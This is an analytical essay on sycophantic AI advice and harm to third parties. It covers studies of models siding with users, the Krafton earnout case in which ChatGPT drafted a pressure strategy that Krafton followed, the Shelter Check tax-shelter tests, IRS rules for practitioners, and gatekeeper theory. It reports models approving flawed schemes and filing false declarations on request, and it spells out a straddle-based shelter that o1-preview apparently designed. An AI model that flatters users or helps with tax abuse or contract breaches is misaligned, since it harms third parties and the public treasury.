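Across all topics, replies criticized the user's position one-sidedly 46% of the time when the model had picked the other side, compared with 16% when it had picked the same one. In 85% of the critical replies, the model did not disclose that it had a view. Sonnet disclosed having a view in 42% of its critical replies, and Grok in 1%.

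The researchers also found a pattern of internal activity in the three open models that tracked whether the model's chosen side matched the user's. When they pushed this pattern against the model's own side, Qwen's average score fell from +1.29 to −1.76. When they did so only in conversations where the model disagreed with the user, the replies followed the user more. They think this method could keep a model's opinions out of its advice, but it would also make the model more compliant.

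A model that follows its own opinion can be better or worse for third parties than one that follows the user. One group of questions posed moral dilemmas, such as whether to report fraud despite a confidentiality agreement. The models pushed their own views more than four times as hard on these questions as on public policy. If a user leans toward silence, the victims of the fraud are better off with a model that disagrees. The study measured only whose opinion shaped the advice, and it relied on AI judges whose scores nobody had checked against human ratings.

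### When the user has an opponent

The Reddit test relies on the forum having been right about who was at fault. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) avoids this by using 60 disputes between two parties. The researchers wrote an account of the same facts from each side, then swapped which party was "me" and which was "them," along with the order of the accounts. In one dispute, roommates disagree about whether to wash dishes straight after dinner or leave them to soak overnight. A model can support either roommate, but if it supports whichever one is labeled "me," it is siding with the user.

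*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) includes a similar check on 1,591 pairs of Reddit posts, each pair giving the original author's side of a quarrel and the other person's. It counts how often a model tells both people that they were not at fault. Sometimes neither person is at fault, but a model that clears both in most quarrels is probably just agreeing with whoever asks.

Legal advisors also rely on facts that the client supplies. *DLawBench* (2026), a test of AI models in legal consultations, found that models sometimes took the client's unverified story as their premise and used real legal knowledge to support it. The test detects this by comparing how many of the client's facts a memo covers with how well it resolves the disputed ones. A memo that covers many of the facts but resolves the disputed ones badly has repeated the client's story without examining it. King & Spalding's opinion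 for Long-Term Capital Management, which assumed a business purpose, had much the same flaw. However, *DLawBench* measures errors in the memo, not the harm they would do to the opposing party.

AI agents now also deal directly with the other party. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) gives the example of Pine AI, which handles phone disputes over bills and subscriptions for its users. The paper focuses mainly on the risk that an agent trained to help whoever it is talking to might sacrifice its user's interests. An agent that is too helpful to a phone company, for example, costs its user money. But a test that scores only loyalty to the user would miss the opposite problem, where an agent is so loyal that it misleads the company's staff.

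### Disputes over what to count

Researchers also disagree about what sycophancy is. In *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) reviewed earlier work and found five main ways of measuring it, from describing the user's background to asking "Are you sure?" after a correct answer. The "Are you sure?" test can't easily show whether a model that changes its answer is trying to please or is simply unreliable. None of the reviewed studies measured whether people saw the answers as sycophantic. Batzner and colleagues recommend a more neutral term, such as "agreeableness bias," for results obtained without human judgments.

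*Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) objects to tests that count any change from a model's first answer as giving in. On a moral dilemma with no correct answer, a model that changes its position may have responded reasonably to a good argument.

Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) supplied some of the missing human judgments in *The Social Sycophancy Scale*. They had 877 people in three samples read conversations and rate the chatbot, then used the ratings to build a scale of eight statements covering uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. Chatbots rated as more sycophantic also tended to be rated as more empathetic, so a developer who tries to reduce one quality may also reduce the other. None of the eight statements mentions anyone outside the conversation, so an assistant that helped a landlord cheat a tenant could get a low score if its tone was dry and it questioned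 a few of the landlord's assumptions.

Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University raised a more specific objection to the *Science* study in a letter quoted in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (Simanaitis, 2026). Meng argued that highly rated online comments may not represent how people treat each other in ordinary life, where they are sycophantic too. Cheng and colleagues replied in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI* that no single human comparison fits an assistant that serves as advisor, editor and neutral outsider at once. They had used people with no stake in the quarrel as the comparison because users often expect an AI model to be neutral, and the results held when they used paid online raters instead.

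I expect a close friend to take the user's side more often than a stranger, so accounting for Meng's objection could shrink the gap between models and humans. The objection is weaker against the experiments on apologies, which compared two kinds of reply and didn't need a human standard. The Red Cross's loss doesn't depend on how sycophancy is defined either.

### From approval training to harm

Approval training can harm a third party through advice only if it makes answers more pleasing, those answers change what users do, and the users' actions leave someone else worse off. The evidence for each step is weaker than for the one before.

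El and Zou tested the first step, as did Williams and colleagues with simulated users. Both teams found that training on approval can produce deceptive or harmful answers. But their experiments used small models and artificial audiences, and ordinary assistants may become sycophantic for other reasons. *Don't Blame The Preferences* measured how often SmolLM3 3B, a small open model, validated users at successive stages of its training.

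| Stage | Advice questions | Posts whose author was at fault |
|---|---|---|
| Before training on example conversations | 18.9% | 4.7% |
| After training on example conversations | 80.9% | 62.0% |
| After training on preferences | 75.6% | 52.1% |
| Final model | 74.2% | 52.7% |

The large increase in validation came when the model learned to imitate example conversations, and preference training then reduced it slightly. As with Claude 2, ratings can't be the whole explanation. They may still contribute, because the example conversations can come from people or models that had already learned to please. In the same model, however, acceptance of a user's questionable framing rose from 73.7% to 82.2% on one set of prompts after preference training.

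Cheng and colleagues tested the second step by randomly assigning people to approving or critical replies. They showed an effect on stated intentions and letters, but not on what anyone later did in a real quarrel. Ibrahim and colleagues' result with a neutral assistant leaves it unclear how much of the effect comes from approval itself.

The third step is mostly an inference. People who receive no apology are plausibly worse off, but neither team asked them. Köbis and colleagues measured a third party's loss, but their models caused it by filing false declarations on request, without first persuading a user of anything.

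Researchers could adapt the tax task to test all three steps together. They could train two copies of a model, one with user approval in its reward signal and one without, and let participants ask for advice before declaring their own income. The difference in what the Red Cross received would measure the harm.

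## AI advice in practice, from a broken contract to tax returns

A lawsuit can provide evidence of what someone did after getting an assistant's advice and who was worse off as a result, which most experiments on sycophancy lack. One such case, about a video game studio, reached judgment in March 2026. The evidence on tax is less direct, and the most useful parts are a test of AI models on known tax shelters and the existing law on advisors and penalties.

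### The earnout Krafton didn't want to pay

In October 2021 the South Korean game publisher Krafton bought Unknown Worlds, which makes the underwater survival game Subnautica. It paid $500 million and promised the sellers an earnout, a further payment of up to $250 million that depended on the studio's revenue. Vice Chancellor Will (2026) explains the formula in *Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc*, a Delaware Court of Chancery decision. Once the studio's revenue in its best four quarters passed $69.8 million, Krafton owed $3.12 for each further dollar, so it would reach the $250 million cap at about $150 million of revenue. Between those two revenue levels, each extra dollar of sales cost Krafton more than it brought in.

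Krafton could therefore save money by delaying a successful game. The contract guarded against this by leaving control of releases with the studio's founders, Charlie Cleveland and Max McGuire, and its chief executive, Ted Gill, for as long as any of them worked there. Krafton could dismiss them only for serious misconduct, such as intentional dishonesty.

In May 2025 Krafton's finance staff projected that releasing Subnautica 2 that August would trigger an earnout of $191.8 million, or $242.2 million in the best case. Changhan Kim, Krafton's chief executive, thought the company had overpaid for the game's studio and feared looking like a "pushover." He began to consider firing the studio's three executives. On June 2 Maria Park, Krafton's head of corporate development, warned him that the company would probably still owe the earnout even if it fired them for cause, and that it might face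 a lawsuit and damage to its reputation.

Kim then asked ChatGPT, which also told him the earnout would be difficult to cancel. At the chatbot's suggestion, he formed a task force, named Project X, to negotiate a deal or take over the studio. He later asked what Krafton should do if the negotiations failed, and ChatGPT drafted a strategy. Will found that Krafton followed most of it over the next month.

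| ChatGPT's recommendation | What Krafton did |
|---|---|
| Present the dispute as one about quality and fans' trust | Posted a message on the studio's websites that falsely said the founders were considering an invitation to lead the game |
| Lock down publishing rights on Steam, the main online store for the studio's games | Took control of publishing on Steam, so the studio couldn't release the game |
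| Prepare materials for a legal defense | Sent the founders a letter of demands and collected evidence of Cleveland's work on films |

When talks stalled in late June, another executive told Kim that a takeover might be easier. Kim replied, "Set a date." On July 1 Krafton dismissed all three. The only reason it gave was that they intended to release the game too early.

Krafton dropped that reason during the lawsuit. It argued instead that the founders had hidden how little they now worked, and that all three executives had downloaded company files. Will found that Krafton had known about the founders' reduced roles and accepted them. She considered the downloads wrong, but the executives had made them to protect the studio and had returned the files. She held that Krafton had broken the contract both by dismissing the three and by seizing control.

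She reinstated Gill, ordered Krafton to restore his access to Steam, and barred it from using the studio's board to block the release. She also extended the earnout deadline by the 258 days Gill had been out of his job, to September 15, 2026. She did not reinstate the founders, because the contract required only one of the three to remain for the studio to keep control.

Will left the question of damages for a second phase, which never took place. Huh and Lee (2026), in *Krafton Reaches Settlement Over Unknown Worlds Dispute, Resolving Legal Uncertainty*, report that the parties settled and filed a notice of dismissal on June 30, and that Krafton didn't disclose the terms. Gill told Bloomberg that he was leaving as part of the deal. According to The Next Web's *Krafton agrees to pay Subnautica 2 bonuses* (2026), the whole staff, including people hired after the acquisition, will receive bonuses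 in three annual installments. Subnautica 2 had gone on sale in May and sold more than four million copies. Since no court ruled on damages, the case didn't establish how much Krafton's conduct cost the sellers.

### What ChatGPT contributed

ChatGPT gave Kim an unwelcome answer and then a plan that suited him, but this isn't necessarily sycophancy, because he had changed the question. He first asked whether Krafton could cancel the earnout, and later what it could do if the sellers refused a deal. The earnout could be hard to cancel and still be open to pressure, so the second answer didn't contradict the first. If anything, the first answer is evidence against sycophancy, because it matched Park's warning and not what Kim wanted to hear.

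Kim admitted at trial that he had deleted that first conversation along with other relevant logs, so its content is known only from his message to Park and his testimony. It might have contained a warning about breaching the contract, or an offer to help find a way around it. The opinion covers what Kim asked and what Krafton then did, but its account of the chats doesn't explain how OpenAI trained ChatGPT, so the case doesn't show that the advice resulted from training on user approval. An assistant trained only to follow instructions competently might have drafted the same plan, much as the models in Köbis and colleagues' experiments filed false reports when people asked them to.

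It is also hard to say how much difference ChatGPT made. Kim had a motive and was thinking about dismissals before he consulted it, and a human consultant could have written a similar plan. Still, Will found that the idea for the task force came from the chatbot and that Krafton's actions closely matched its advice. ChatGPT probably gave Kim a method for reaching a goal he already had.

KPMG's discussion of BLIPS shifted in a similar way when Philip Wiesner asked whether the fee was high enough to cover the risk of litigation. In both cases the decision-maker had heard a good objection and moved on to a different question, which the objection didn't address. An assistant makes this easy because it will readily take up the next question. Unlike a colleague, it also won't remember advising against the whole idea last week unless the developer has given it memory.

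Will also used the chats as evidence that Krafton's stated reasons were a pretext, Dhanawade, Favia and Stanger write in *How a Buyer’s AI Conversations Sank Its Earnout Avoidance Strategy*. They add that the ruling sets no new legal standard for the use of AI, but that conversations with a chatbot may lack the confidentiality that protects talks with a lawyer. If a taxpayer asks a chatbot how to disguise a transaction, the conversation may give the government strong evidence against them.

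### Testing models on known tax shelters

Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025), in *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?*, tested whether AI models could understand tax schemes, complete them and invent new ones. Their dataset, Shelter Check, contains 36 known American strategies. Of these, 29 come from the IRS's published listed transactions, four from court cases, two from publicized flaws in the 2017 tax law and one from an IRS news release. These sources leave out details a taxpayer would need, so a tax expert had to reconstruct each scheme step by step. This took at least nine hours per strategy, and many experts in the field charge over $1,000 an hour.

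Each entry gives the relevant law, the taxpayer's starting position, the goal, the steps and a legal analysis. The researchers also wrote a sabotaged version of every strategy by replacing one step so that the strategy fails. In one scheme, a foreigner owns an asset with a basis of $100 and a current value of $20, and a trust passes the unused $80 loss to an American taxpayer. In the sabotaged version, the foreigner rather than the American takes the property out of the trust, so the American gets no tax benefit.

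The researchers asked whether each scheme was correct and whether it was "viable," which they treat as having a reasonable basis, the lowest level of tax opinion. The table shows how many of the 36 schemes each model called viable when it didn't have the expert's analysis.

| Model | Original strategies | Sabotaged strategies |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 35 | 12 |
| Claude 4 | 35 | 20 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 34 | 14 |
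| Llama 3.3 70B | 36 | 31 |

An expert would not have called any of the sabotaged schemes viable. Suppose people bring Claude 4 a hundred schemes, and only ten have a reasonable basis. At these rates, it would approve all or nearly all of those ten, but also 50 of the other 90, so only about one in six approved schemes would have a reasonable basis.

Blair-Stanek and colleagues call this agreement bias. It may not be sycophancy, because the prompts didn't tell the model which answer the user hoped for. The wording may have encouraged the model to say yes, since the question was whether an analysis was potentially viable "even if it is not necessarily correct." The three newer models did better on the stricter question, calling none of the sabotaged schemes correct. But the researchers had kept revising the sabotage until that happened, so this result doesn't measure the models' reliability.

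In early versions, the models rescued broken schemes by assuming helpful facts that nobody had given them, and the researchers had to rule those facts out explicitly. King & Spalding's opinion for Long-Term Capital Management also depended on convenient assumptions, but the client had supplied those.

### A new strategy from o1-preview

The models were worse at designing schemes. When the researchers blanked out one step of a strategy, even the best results matched the missing step only slightly more than half the time. In a harder test, OpenAI's o1-preview and Claude 3.5 had to produce a whole strategy from only the law, the starting facts and the goal. A tax expert graded the 72 strategies from 0 to 3, giving a 3 to any that would work legally and make basic commercial sense, even if it differed from the known one. o1-preview earned a 3 on 11 of its 36 strategies, and Claude 3.5 on seven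 of its 36.

One of o1-preview's top-graded strategies appears to be new. It uses a common trust fund, which pools money from several trusts, and a straddle, a pair of bets in which one gains what the other loses. The following figures are invented to show how it works.

1. A taxpayer owns 90% of the fund, which enters a straddle. One side falls by $10 million and the other rises by $10 million.
2. The fund closes the losing side. The taxpayer reports 90% of the loss, or $9 million.
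3. The other participants put in enough money to cut the taxpayer's share to 10%.
4. Later in the same tax year, the fund closes the winning side. The taxpayer reports 10% of the gain, or $1 million.

The taxpayer has a net tax loss of $8 million even though the fund has broken even. Congress restricted straddles because traders used them to claim a loss in one year and postpone the matching gain, but this strategy avoids the restriction by closing both sides in the same year. The other participants still have to report the other $9 million of gain, so the group saves tax only if they pay lower rates or have losses to set against it.

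The researchers searched court decisions, IRS documents and other material and found no earlier example. They concede that o1-preview might have seen one in private planning documents during training, but think this unlikely because advisors guard such documents closely. The top grade is an expert's judgment, and a court could disagree. A straddle whose two sides cancel out could be challenged as lacking economic substance, an objection that defeated several of the older shelters.

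These models date from 2024 and 2025, and today's are much more capable, so they would probably produce working strategies more often. Greater ability may not reduce agreement bias to the same degree. The larger and more recent models in this test agreed less than Llama did, but Bhattacharjee and colleagues still found the problem in their 2026 tests.

The same ability could help the IRS find loopholes before promoters do, which is the researchers' goal. They gave the full dataset to IRS researchers and published only five of the strategies, partly to keep the rest from people who would use AI to design shelters. They put the annual cost of tax-minimization schemes at more than $600 billion, but the IRS document they cite estimates all unpaid tax, including tax on income that people never reported, and shelters account for only part of that total.

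For now, checking a strategy takes more work than drafting one. KPMG's specialists spent months on BLIPS, whereas o1-preview drafted a strategy from a single prompt. But 25 of its 36 attempts fell short of the top grade, and other models' grades agreed poorly with the expert's. Claude 4 gave a higher grade than the expert to half the strategies it assessed. Someone who used one model to design shelters and another to review them would get a second opinion with about as little independence as Brown & Wood's.

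### Rules for professionals who use AI

On June 24, 2026, the IRS's Office of Professional Responsibility issued an alert for tax professionals who use generative AI. Peck's *Can Your Tax Advisor Use AI?* describes it as the Office's first on the subject. The Office enforces Circular 230, the Treasury's rules of conduct for people who practice before the IRS. The alert explains how existing duties apply to AI use and creates no new ones. Bramwell (2026) reprints it in full in *IRS Sets Introductory Guidelines on AI Use for Tax Professionals*.

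Practitioners must check every fact, citation and calculation from an AI model before it goes to a client or the IRS. They must understand the technology well enough to judge whether its output is suitable. The heads of a firm must train staff, vet outside tools and document their procedures. The firm may not bill for hours that AI saved. As a warning, the Office cites a report that Deloitte Australia wrote for the Australian government. The report contained invented quotations from a judge and references to nonexistent reports, and Deloitte reportedly refunded part of its fee.

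Section 10.37, on written advice, is the most relevant rule for tax opinions. It requires a practitioner to base the advice on reasonable assumptions, make reasonable efforts to find the relevant facts, and ignore the chance that the IRS won't audit the return. The Office adds that relying on an AI model may be unreasonable if its logic is opaque. Taken literally, that covers every large language model, since nobody can fully trace how one reaches a conclusion. In practice, the Office seems to want practitioners to treat the output as a draft and verify it themselves.

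Most of the alert concerns fabricated material and confidential data. It mentions bias in general terms but not the tendency to agree with the user, which is harder to catch. A practitioner can find fictitious cases by looking up the citations, but that check won't show that the model left out real cases against the client. Section 10.37 requires advice to take account of the applicable law, so a one-sided memo could still break the rules. The practitioner would have to do independent research to notice the omission, and the experiments on tax professionals suggest that people who know what the client wants tend to favor it in their own searches.

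The National Law Review lists attorneys, certified public accountants and enrolled agents (tax specialists licensed by the IRS) among the people the alert covers. Many others who give tax advice fall outside it. In *Loving v. IRS* (2014), a federal appeals court held that the statute behind Circular 230 lets the Treasury regulate people who represent taxpayers before it, and that merely preparing a return is not representation. The IRS's *Drawing the Line* (2026), an alert the Office issued four months before the one on AI, is about this boundary.

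Circular 230 requires tax practitioners to base their advice on reasonable assumptions and forbids them from counting on a low audit rate, but it doesn't cover a chatbot that a taxpayer consults directly. The chatbot doesn't represent anyone before the IRS and has no license for the IRS's Office of Professional Responsibility to suspend, and the company that runs it doesn't become a practitioner by answering questions about deductions. An accountant who pastes a chatbot's answer into a letter is responsible for it under Circular 230, but nobody is if the client gets the same answer directly from the chatbot. Other laws may apply to the developer.

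### Taxpayers who ask a chatbot directly

The Office says that virtually all professional tax firms use some form of AI, which it defines broadly enough to include legal research services. It gives no figure for taxpayers who use chatbots on their own returns, and the returns can't provide one. A paid preparer has to sign the return and enter an identification number, which lets Avivi and colleagues follow clients who switch preparers. When someone files after asking ChatGPT, the return looks like any other self-prepared return, and the IRS can't tell from it whether the advice was good, bad or ignored.

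Surveys could establish how many people ask AI assistants about their taxes, but they would be weak evidence of harm, because some people ask what a form means and others ask for help justifying a doubtful deduction. Even someone who asks for that help may be better off than without an assistant if it refuses. Like a paid preparer, an assistant could improve compliance with some rules and worsen it with others. To measure the effect on revenue, a researcher would need to compare similar taxpayers with and without an assistant and know what each actually owed.

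### Whether a chatbot's advice could prevent a penalty

A taxpayer who claimed a deduction on a chatbot's advice might cite that advice to avoid a penalty if the IRS rejected the deduction. Under existing legal authority, a chatbot's advice is a poor basis for this defense.

The Treasury regulation on this defense treats advice as the analysis or conclusion of a person other than the taxpayer, and an AI model isn't a legal person. A taxpayer could argue that the advice really comes from the company behind the model, but would then have to meet the test in *Neonatology Associates v. Commissioner*, a Tax Court decision from 2000. Under that test, the taxpayer must show that the advisor was a competent professional with enough expertise to justify reliance, that the taxpayer gave the advisor the necessary and accurate information, and that the taxpayer relied on the advice in good faith. The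 first condition is the obstacle, though a saved conversation might prove the second better than most clients can, because it records exactly what the taxpayer disclosed.

Cases about tax software support the same conclusion. In *Bunney v. Commissioner* (2000), the Tax Court refused to excuse a taxpayer who blamed his program, observing that such software is only as good as the information its user enters. In *Olsen v. Commissioner* (2011), the court excused a man who made one isolated mistake while entering figures, but it did so because he had been careful, not because it accepted the software as an advisor. The comparison with chatbots is imperfect because a chatbot offers conclusions about the law as well as doing arithmetic. People are therefore more likely to rely on a chatbot, though it is no more a professional than tax software is.

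The taxpayer may still avoid penalties in two other ways. The regulation gives most weight to the taxpayer's own effort to work out the correct tax, and it can excuse an honest misunderstanding that was reasonable given the person's experience and knowledge. Someone with a simple job and a confusing form might use a chat log to show a real effort, but a wealthy investor with an $8 million paper loss could hardly do so. The taxpayer may also avoid some penalties if the position had substantial authority, whoever suggested it. Even a leading law firm's opinion doesn't count as authority for this purpose, but the cases and statutes it cites do. A chatbot can therefore help if it finds a relevant precedent rather than inventing one.

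For most users, the defense is worth very little. Suppose the designer from the earlier example deducts an $8,000 holiday in Italy and saves $2,000 in tax. A 20% penalty would be $400. If she has a 1% chance of being audited and a 90% chance of losing the audit, protection from that penalty is worth $3.60 to her. KPMG's clients paid tens of thousands of dollars for a signed letter that might protect them from penalties. Someone who asks a chatbot about a holiday wants the deduction, and would probably claim it without that protection.

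### Many small errors instead of a few large ones

An AI assistant's errors could add up to a large loss even if each one were small. If its bad advice cost $500 per return, it would take 2.8 million returns to match the $1.4 billion that the government lost on BLIPS, which is possible for a popular assistant. KPMG had to look for buyers, and only people with very large gains could justify its fees. An assistant costs little or nothing to use, and its users come to it with their own questions.

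The IRS could fight BLIPS by naming the transaction and pursuing its buyers, each of whom owed millions of dollars. An AI assistant's advice has no single design to name, because each answer is written for one user's circumstances. It might tell one user that a holiday was a business trip and another that a spare bedroom is an office. An examiner who spends a day recovering $500 from one of them may cost the government more than that in salary and overhead.

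The errors would still all come from the same model. If it gave millions of people the same wrong answer about home offices, home office claims would rise across the country, and the IRS might notice the increase even though no single return looked unusual. The IRS would then have to work out whether the cause was an AI assistant, a change in how people work or a popular video. The conversations that could show the cause are on the developer's servers.

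## What an advisor owes to people who are not its client

The Treasury's rules of conduct don't cover an AI assistant that advises a taxpayer directly, so the assistant's developer decides how much weight it gives to the public treasury or to anyone else outside the conversation. Tax lawyers have disagreed for decades about what they themselves owe to people other than their clients. Some see the advisor as the client's agent, who should press every arguable point within the law and let the government defend itself. Others think the advisor also has a duty to the tax system, as a gatekeeper whose approval the client needs and who can stop wrongdoing by withholding it.

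### The client's agent

The case for treating the advisor as the client's agent begins with the principle that a citizen owes only the tax the law requires. Judge Learned Hand wrote in 1934 that nobody has even a patriotic duty to increase his taxes. The government writes the law, can rewrite it, and employs auditors and lawyers to enforce it, while the client has only the advisor. An advisor who holds back a respectable argument to protect the Treasury has decided the dispute against his own client before any judge has heard it.

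Some judges would have agreed with the client. Suppose 100 taxpayers have different positions, each with a 40% chance of being correct, and every advisor refuses to support anything below 50%. All 100 would pay the tax, including about 40 who didn't owe it. The law would also stay unsettled, since nobody would bring the cases that could settle it.

An agent still can't lie to the IRS or help with fraud, and Hand himself ruled against the taxpayer in the 1934 case because her corporate reorganization had no business purpose. An agent also owes the client an honest forecast. *Lowering the Bar* (Ventry 2022, first published in 2006) cites ethical guidance from the American Bar Association (ABA) that lets an advocate resolve doubts about the law in the client's favor but requires an adviser to give his opinion of how the courts would probably rule. A lawyer who tells a client that a weak shelter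 will probably succeed has therefore failed as an agent too, and so has an AI assistant that calls the designer's holiday a business trip. The agent and gatekeeper views differ only on what an advisor should do after giving an honest opinion.

### When gatekeepers work

In *Lawyers and Justice* (1988), the philosopher David Luban doubts that a professional role can excuse conduct that would otherwise be wrong. Under what he calls the adversary system excuse, a lawyer who helps a client do something lawful but harmful says that his role requires it, and that the role belongs to a system that produces justice overall. Luban replies that the excuse is only as good as the system behind it. He accepts it for criminal defense, where it protects one person against the power of the state, but finds it much weaker in most other legal work. The argument for criminal defense is harder to apply to tax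 lawyers, even though their clients also face the state, because a prosecutor has to prove the case in court, whereas the IRS never examines most returns.

Even if Luban is right, making advisors responsible for their clients' conduct may not work. Reinier Kraakman, a law professor, set out four conditions for this approach in *Gatekeepers* (1986). First, penalties on the wrongdoers must be too weak to deter them. Second, the gatekeepers, here the advisors, must lack enough reason of their own to refuse to help. Third, they must be able to prevent the misconduct reliably, regardless of what the wrongdoer wants or who else he could turn to. Fourth, the law must be able to make them detect the misconduct at a reasonable cost.

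| Kraakman's condition | Firm that writes tax opinions | AI assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Penalties on clients are too weak | Yes, when audits are rare | Yes, for the same reason |
| Gatekeeper has too little reason to refuse | Yes, if fees depend on approval | Probably, if user approval counts in training |
| Refusal reliably stops the client | Partly, since another firm may agree | Rarely, since other assistants and lawyers are available |
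| Detection is affordable | Yes, if the firm designed the deal | Partly, since it knows only what the user types |

The third condition is the main difficulty for assistants. A law firm has some power over a client because a buyer without a legal opinion has little protection from penalties. A chatbot can withhold only its help, because its approval has almost no legal value.

Gatekeeping can also interfere with advice. The Supreme Court has described the auditors who certify companies' accounts as a "public watchdog" that owes its ultimate allegiance to creditors, shareholders and investors rather than to the company that pays. In his Senate testimony on KPMG, Johnson argued that nobody can fight the IRS for a client and remain skeptical about the same client's accounts, so he wanted separate firms to do the two jobs. Perkins (2014), in *The Tax Lawyer as Gatekeeper*, argues that the gatekeeping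 functions the government has given lawyers are imprecise and inconsistent, cause conflicts with clients, get in the way of sound advice and work poorly as a deterrent.

### The bar's dispute over tax returns

*The Rise of Law and the Fall of Circular 230* (Hatfield, 2021) describes how American tax lawyers debated their duties to clients and to the tax system in the two decades after 1945, partly in the language of Cold War patriotism. Their committee then asked the ABA's ethics committee when a lawyer could advise a doubtful position on a return without telling the IRS about the doubt. The ethics committee restated the question in terms of its general rules for lawyers and answered it from an advocate's perspective in Formal Opinion 314 (1965). It treated the IRS as an adversary and let lawyers recommend the position most favorable to the client, as long as that position had a reasonable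 basis.

By 1984 the ABA's own Tax Section thought lawyers were using the reasonable basis standard to justify any "colorable claim" and gamble on not being audited. Bernard Wolfman told a Section meeting that a reasonable basis was "anything you can articulate without laughing." The Section asked for a stricter rule requiring a position to be "meritorious" and have a "practical and realistic possibility of success." It also wanted the committee to accept that "a tax return is not a submission in an adversary proceeding."

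The committee refused, and in Formal Opinion 85-352, issued in July 1985, it required good faith and "some realistic possibility of success," leaving out the words "meritorious" and "practical." A lawyer could recommend a position he expected to lose, and the client didn't have to disclose the doubt on the return. The committee reasoned that filing a return might be the first step toward a dispute with the IRS. The following year, a Tax Section task force interpreted the new phrase to mean about a one-in-three chance, though the ethics committee never approved that number.

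Ventry and other critics point out that the committee's reasoning was circular. It let the lawyer act as an advocate because of the prospect of a dispute, and it thought a dispute was most likely when the position was aggressive, so more aggressive advice gave the lawyer more freedom. Ventry also accuses the committee of authorizing lawyers to help clients evade tax. That seems too strong, because evasion requires a willful violation and a position with a one-in-three chance of success has some legal support. He is more persuasive about the harm to clients. A client at the time needed substantial authority or adequate disclosure to avoid a penalty, so a lawyer could meet the ABA's standard and still lead the client into one. Wolfman was more generous, and considered the new opinion an improvement that didn't go far enough.

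The opinion left marketed shelters to an earlier opinion, from 1982, because those shelters raised different issues, including "third party reliance." The committee meant reliance by investors who were not the lawyer's clients, not the effect on other taxpayers who would have to make up the lost revenue.

In 2007 Congress raised the standard for paid tax preparers, including lawyers, to "more likely than not" without consulting the tax bar. In 2008 it lowered the ordinary standard to "substantial authority". The 2008 change settled how strong a position had to be, but not whether a lawyer has any duty to the tax system beyond meeting that standard.

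### Arguments that nobody answers

One-sided advice is safer in court because the opposing lawyer replies to it and looks for cases the first lawyer left out, and a judge reads both sides. A lawyer who knows of a binding decision that hurts his client's case must cite it if the opponent hasn't. The preamble to the ABA's model rules allows a lawyer to fight for a client and assume that justice is being done "when an opposing party is well represented."

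The government usually has no representative present when someone files a tax return. According to Ventry, it audited 1.2% of returns in 1985. Suppose lawyers make 1,000 one-sided arguments that are wrong, and an opponent who examines one exposes the error 80% of the time. In court, where an opponent examines every argument, about 200 of the errors go undetected. On tax returns, at the 1985 audit rate, the government examines only 12 of the arguments, and about 990 errors go undetected.

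Theodore Falk, another critic of the 1985 opinion, disliked this reasoning even though he agreed that a return isn't a move in a lawsuit. He argued that if lawyers must be forthcoming because the IRS is weak, they could be less forthcoming with a government that had better auditors, and a duty shouldn't depend on the likelihood of getting caught. He preferred to say that a citizen pays taxes for the government, not against it. Ventry replied that the Tax Section had instead meant that an agency that almost never appears isn't an adversary. Falk is right that a low audit rate can't create a duty to be honest, but it does increase the damage one-sided advice causes, because an error on an unexamined return stays uncorrected.

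The same applies to a letter an assistant drafts for a landlord. A one-sided letter may do little harm if the tenant hires a lawyer and disputes the claim, but if she believes the letter and moves out, nobody will test the argument.

### The developers' written rules

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's written rules for its models, lists three goals. One is to "prevent our models from causing serious harm to users or others," and another is to protect OpenAI from legal and reputational harm. *Our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) repeats the goals and explains that they are not direct instructions to the model. Benefiting humanity is OpenAI's own aim, "not a goal we want our models to pursue autonomously." The model should instead obey a "chain of command" made up of the Model Spec and relevant instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. This is close to the agent theory,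 with limits that OpenAI sets in advance.

OpenAI updated the document again on August 18, 2026. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), one change clarifies how an assistant should handle false or unsupported premises, which matters for tax advice because clients supply the facts. None of the main changes listed in the notes is specifically about people outside the conversation.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) gives more prominence to people who are not the client. Anthropic wants Claude to be helpful to the people it works with or for, "as well as to society," and compares Claude to a contractor who builds what the client asks for but won't break the safety codes that protect other people.

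The comparison with a builder works well when the law is clear. A builder can look up how long a fire door must resist a fire, and an assistant can just as easily refuse to write a false invoice. An arguable tax shelter is harder because experts disagree about what the tax code requires. Anthropic seems to leave most such cases to Claude's judgment. *Claude’s new constitution*, Anthropic's announcement of the constitution, describes weighing the values at stake, and its example of an absolute prohibition is a ban on significant help with a bioweapons attack.

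### Four responses to an arguable shelter

Suppose a business owner asks an assistant to help him set up a scheme like the straddle that o1-preview designed. He would claim a loss of $8 million and save $1.6 million in tax. The scheme has no purpose except to save tax, but it breaks no explicit rule. The assistant correctly estimates a 35% chance that a court would uphold it. The chance of an audit is 10%.

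Neither theory supports the assistant drafting the documents without comment, because the owner would learn nothing about the risk he was taking.

The assistant could comply and give the owner a candid estimate, as it should under the agent theory. But the estimate probably wouldn't discourage him. He has a 6.5% chance of being audited and losing, in which case he would owe the tax and a 20% penalty, or $1.92 million in total. His average cost is therefore about $125,000, compared with $1.6 million if he reports honestly. Even if an audit were certain and the penalty were 40%, his average cost would be about $1.46 million before fees and interest. A candid estimate would protect the owner from an unpleasant surprise, but the Treasury would still lose the money. If the assistant also mentions how rare audits are, which Circular 230 forbids a practitioner to consider in written advice, it may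 encourage him.

A gatekeeper would decline, and a paid preparer might too, since 35% falls short of the more-likely-than-not test for shelters. But the owner could go to another assistant or hire a lawyer. Reconstructing a known shelter took the Shelter Check expert at least nine hours, so at $1,000 an hour a refusal might cost the owner about $9,000. That would deter someone who hopes to save $2,000 but not someone who expects to save $1.6 million.

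Or the assistant could report him to the IRS, which might recover the tax but would turn his advisor into an informant.

The assistant has options between full help and refusal. It can explain the law, give the odds in court, and say plainly that the scheme looks abusive. It can offer to help only if the owner discloses the position on his return. It can refuse to write that he expects a profit if he has said he doesn't, or to label the loss, as Long-Term Capital Management did, so that an examiner will miss it. An agent would also refuse those last two requests, because an agent may not help deceive the IRS.

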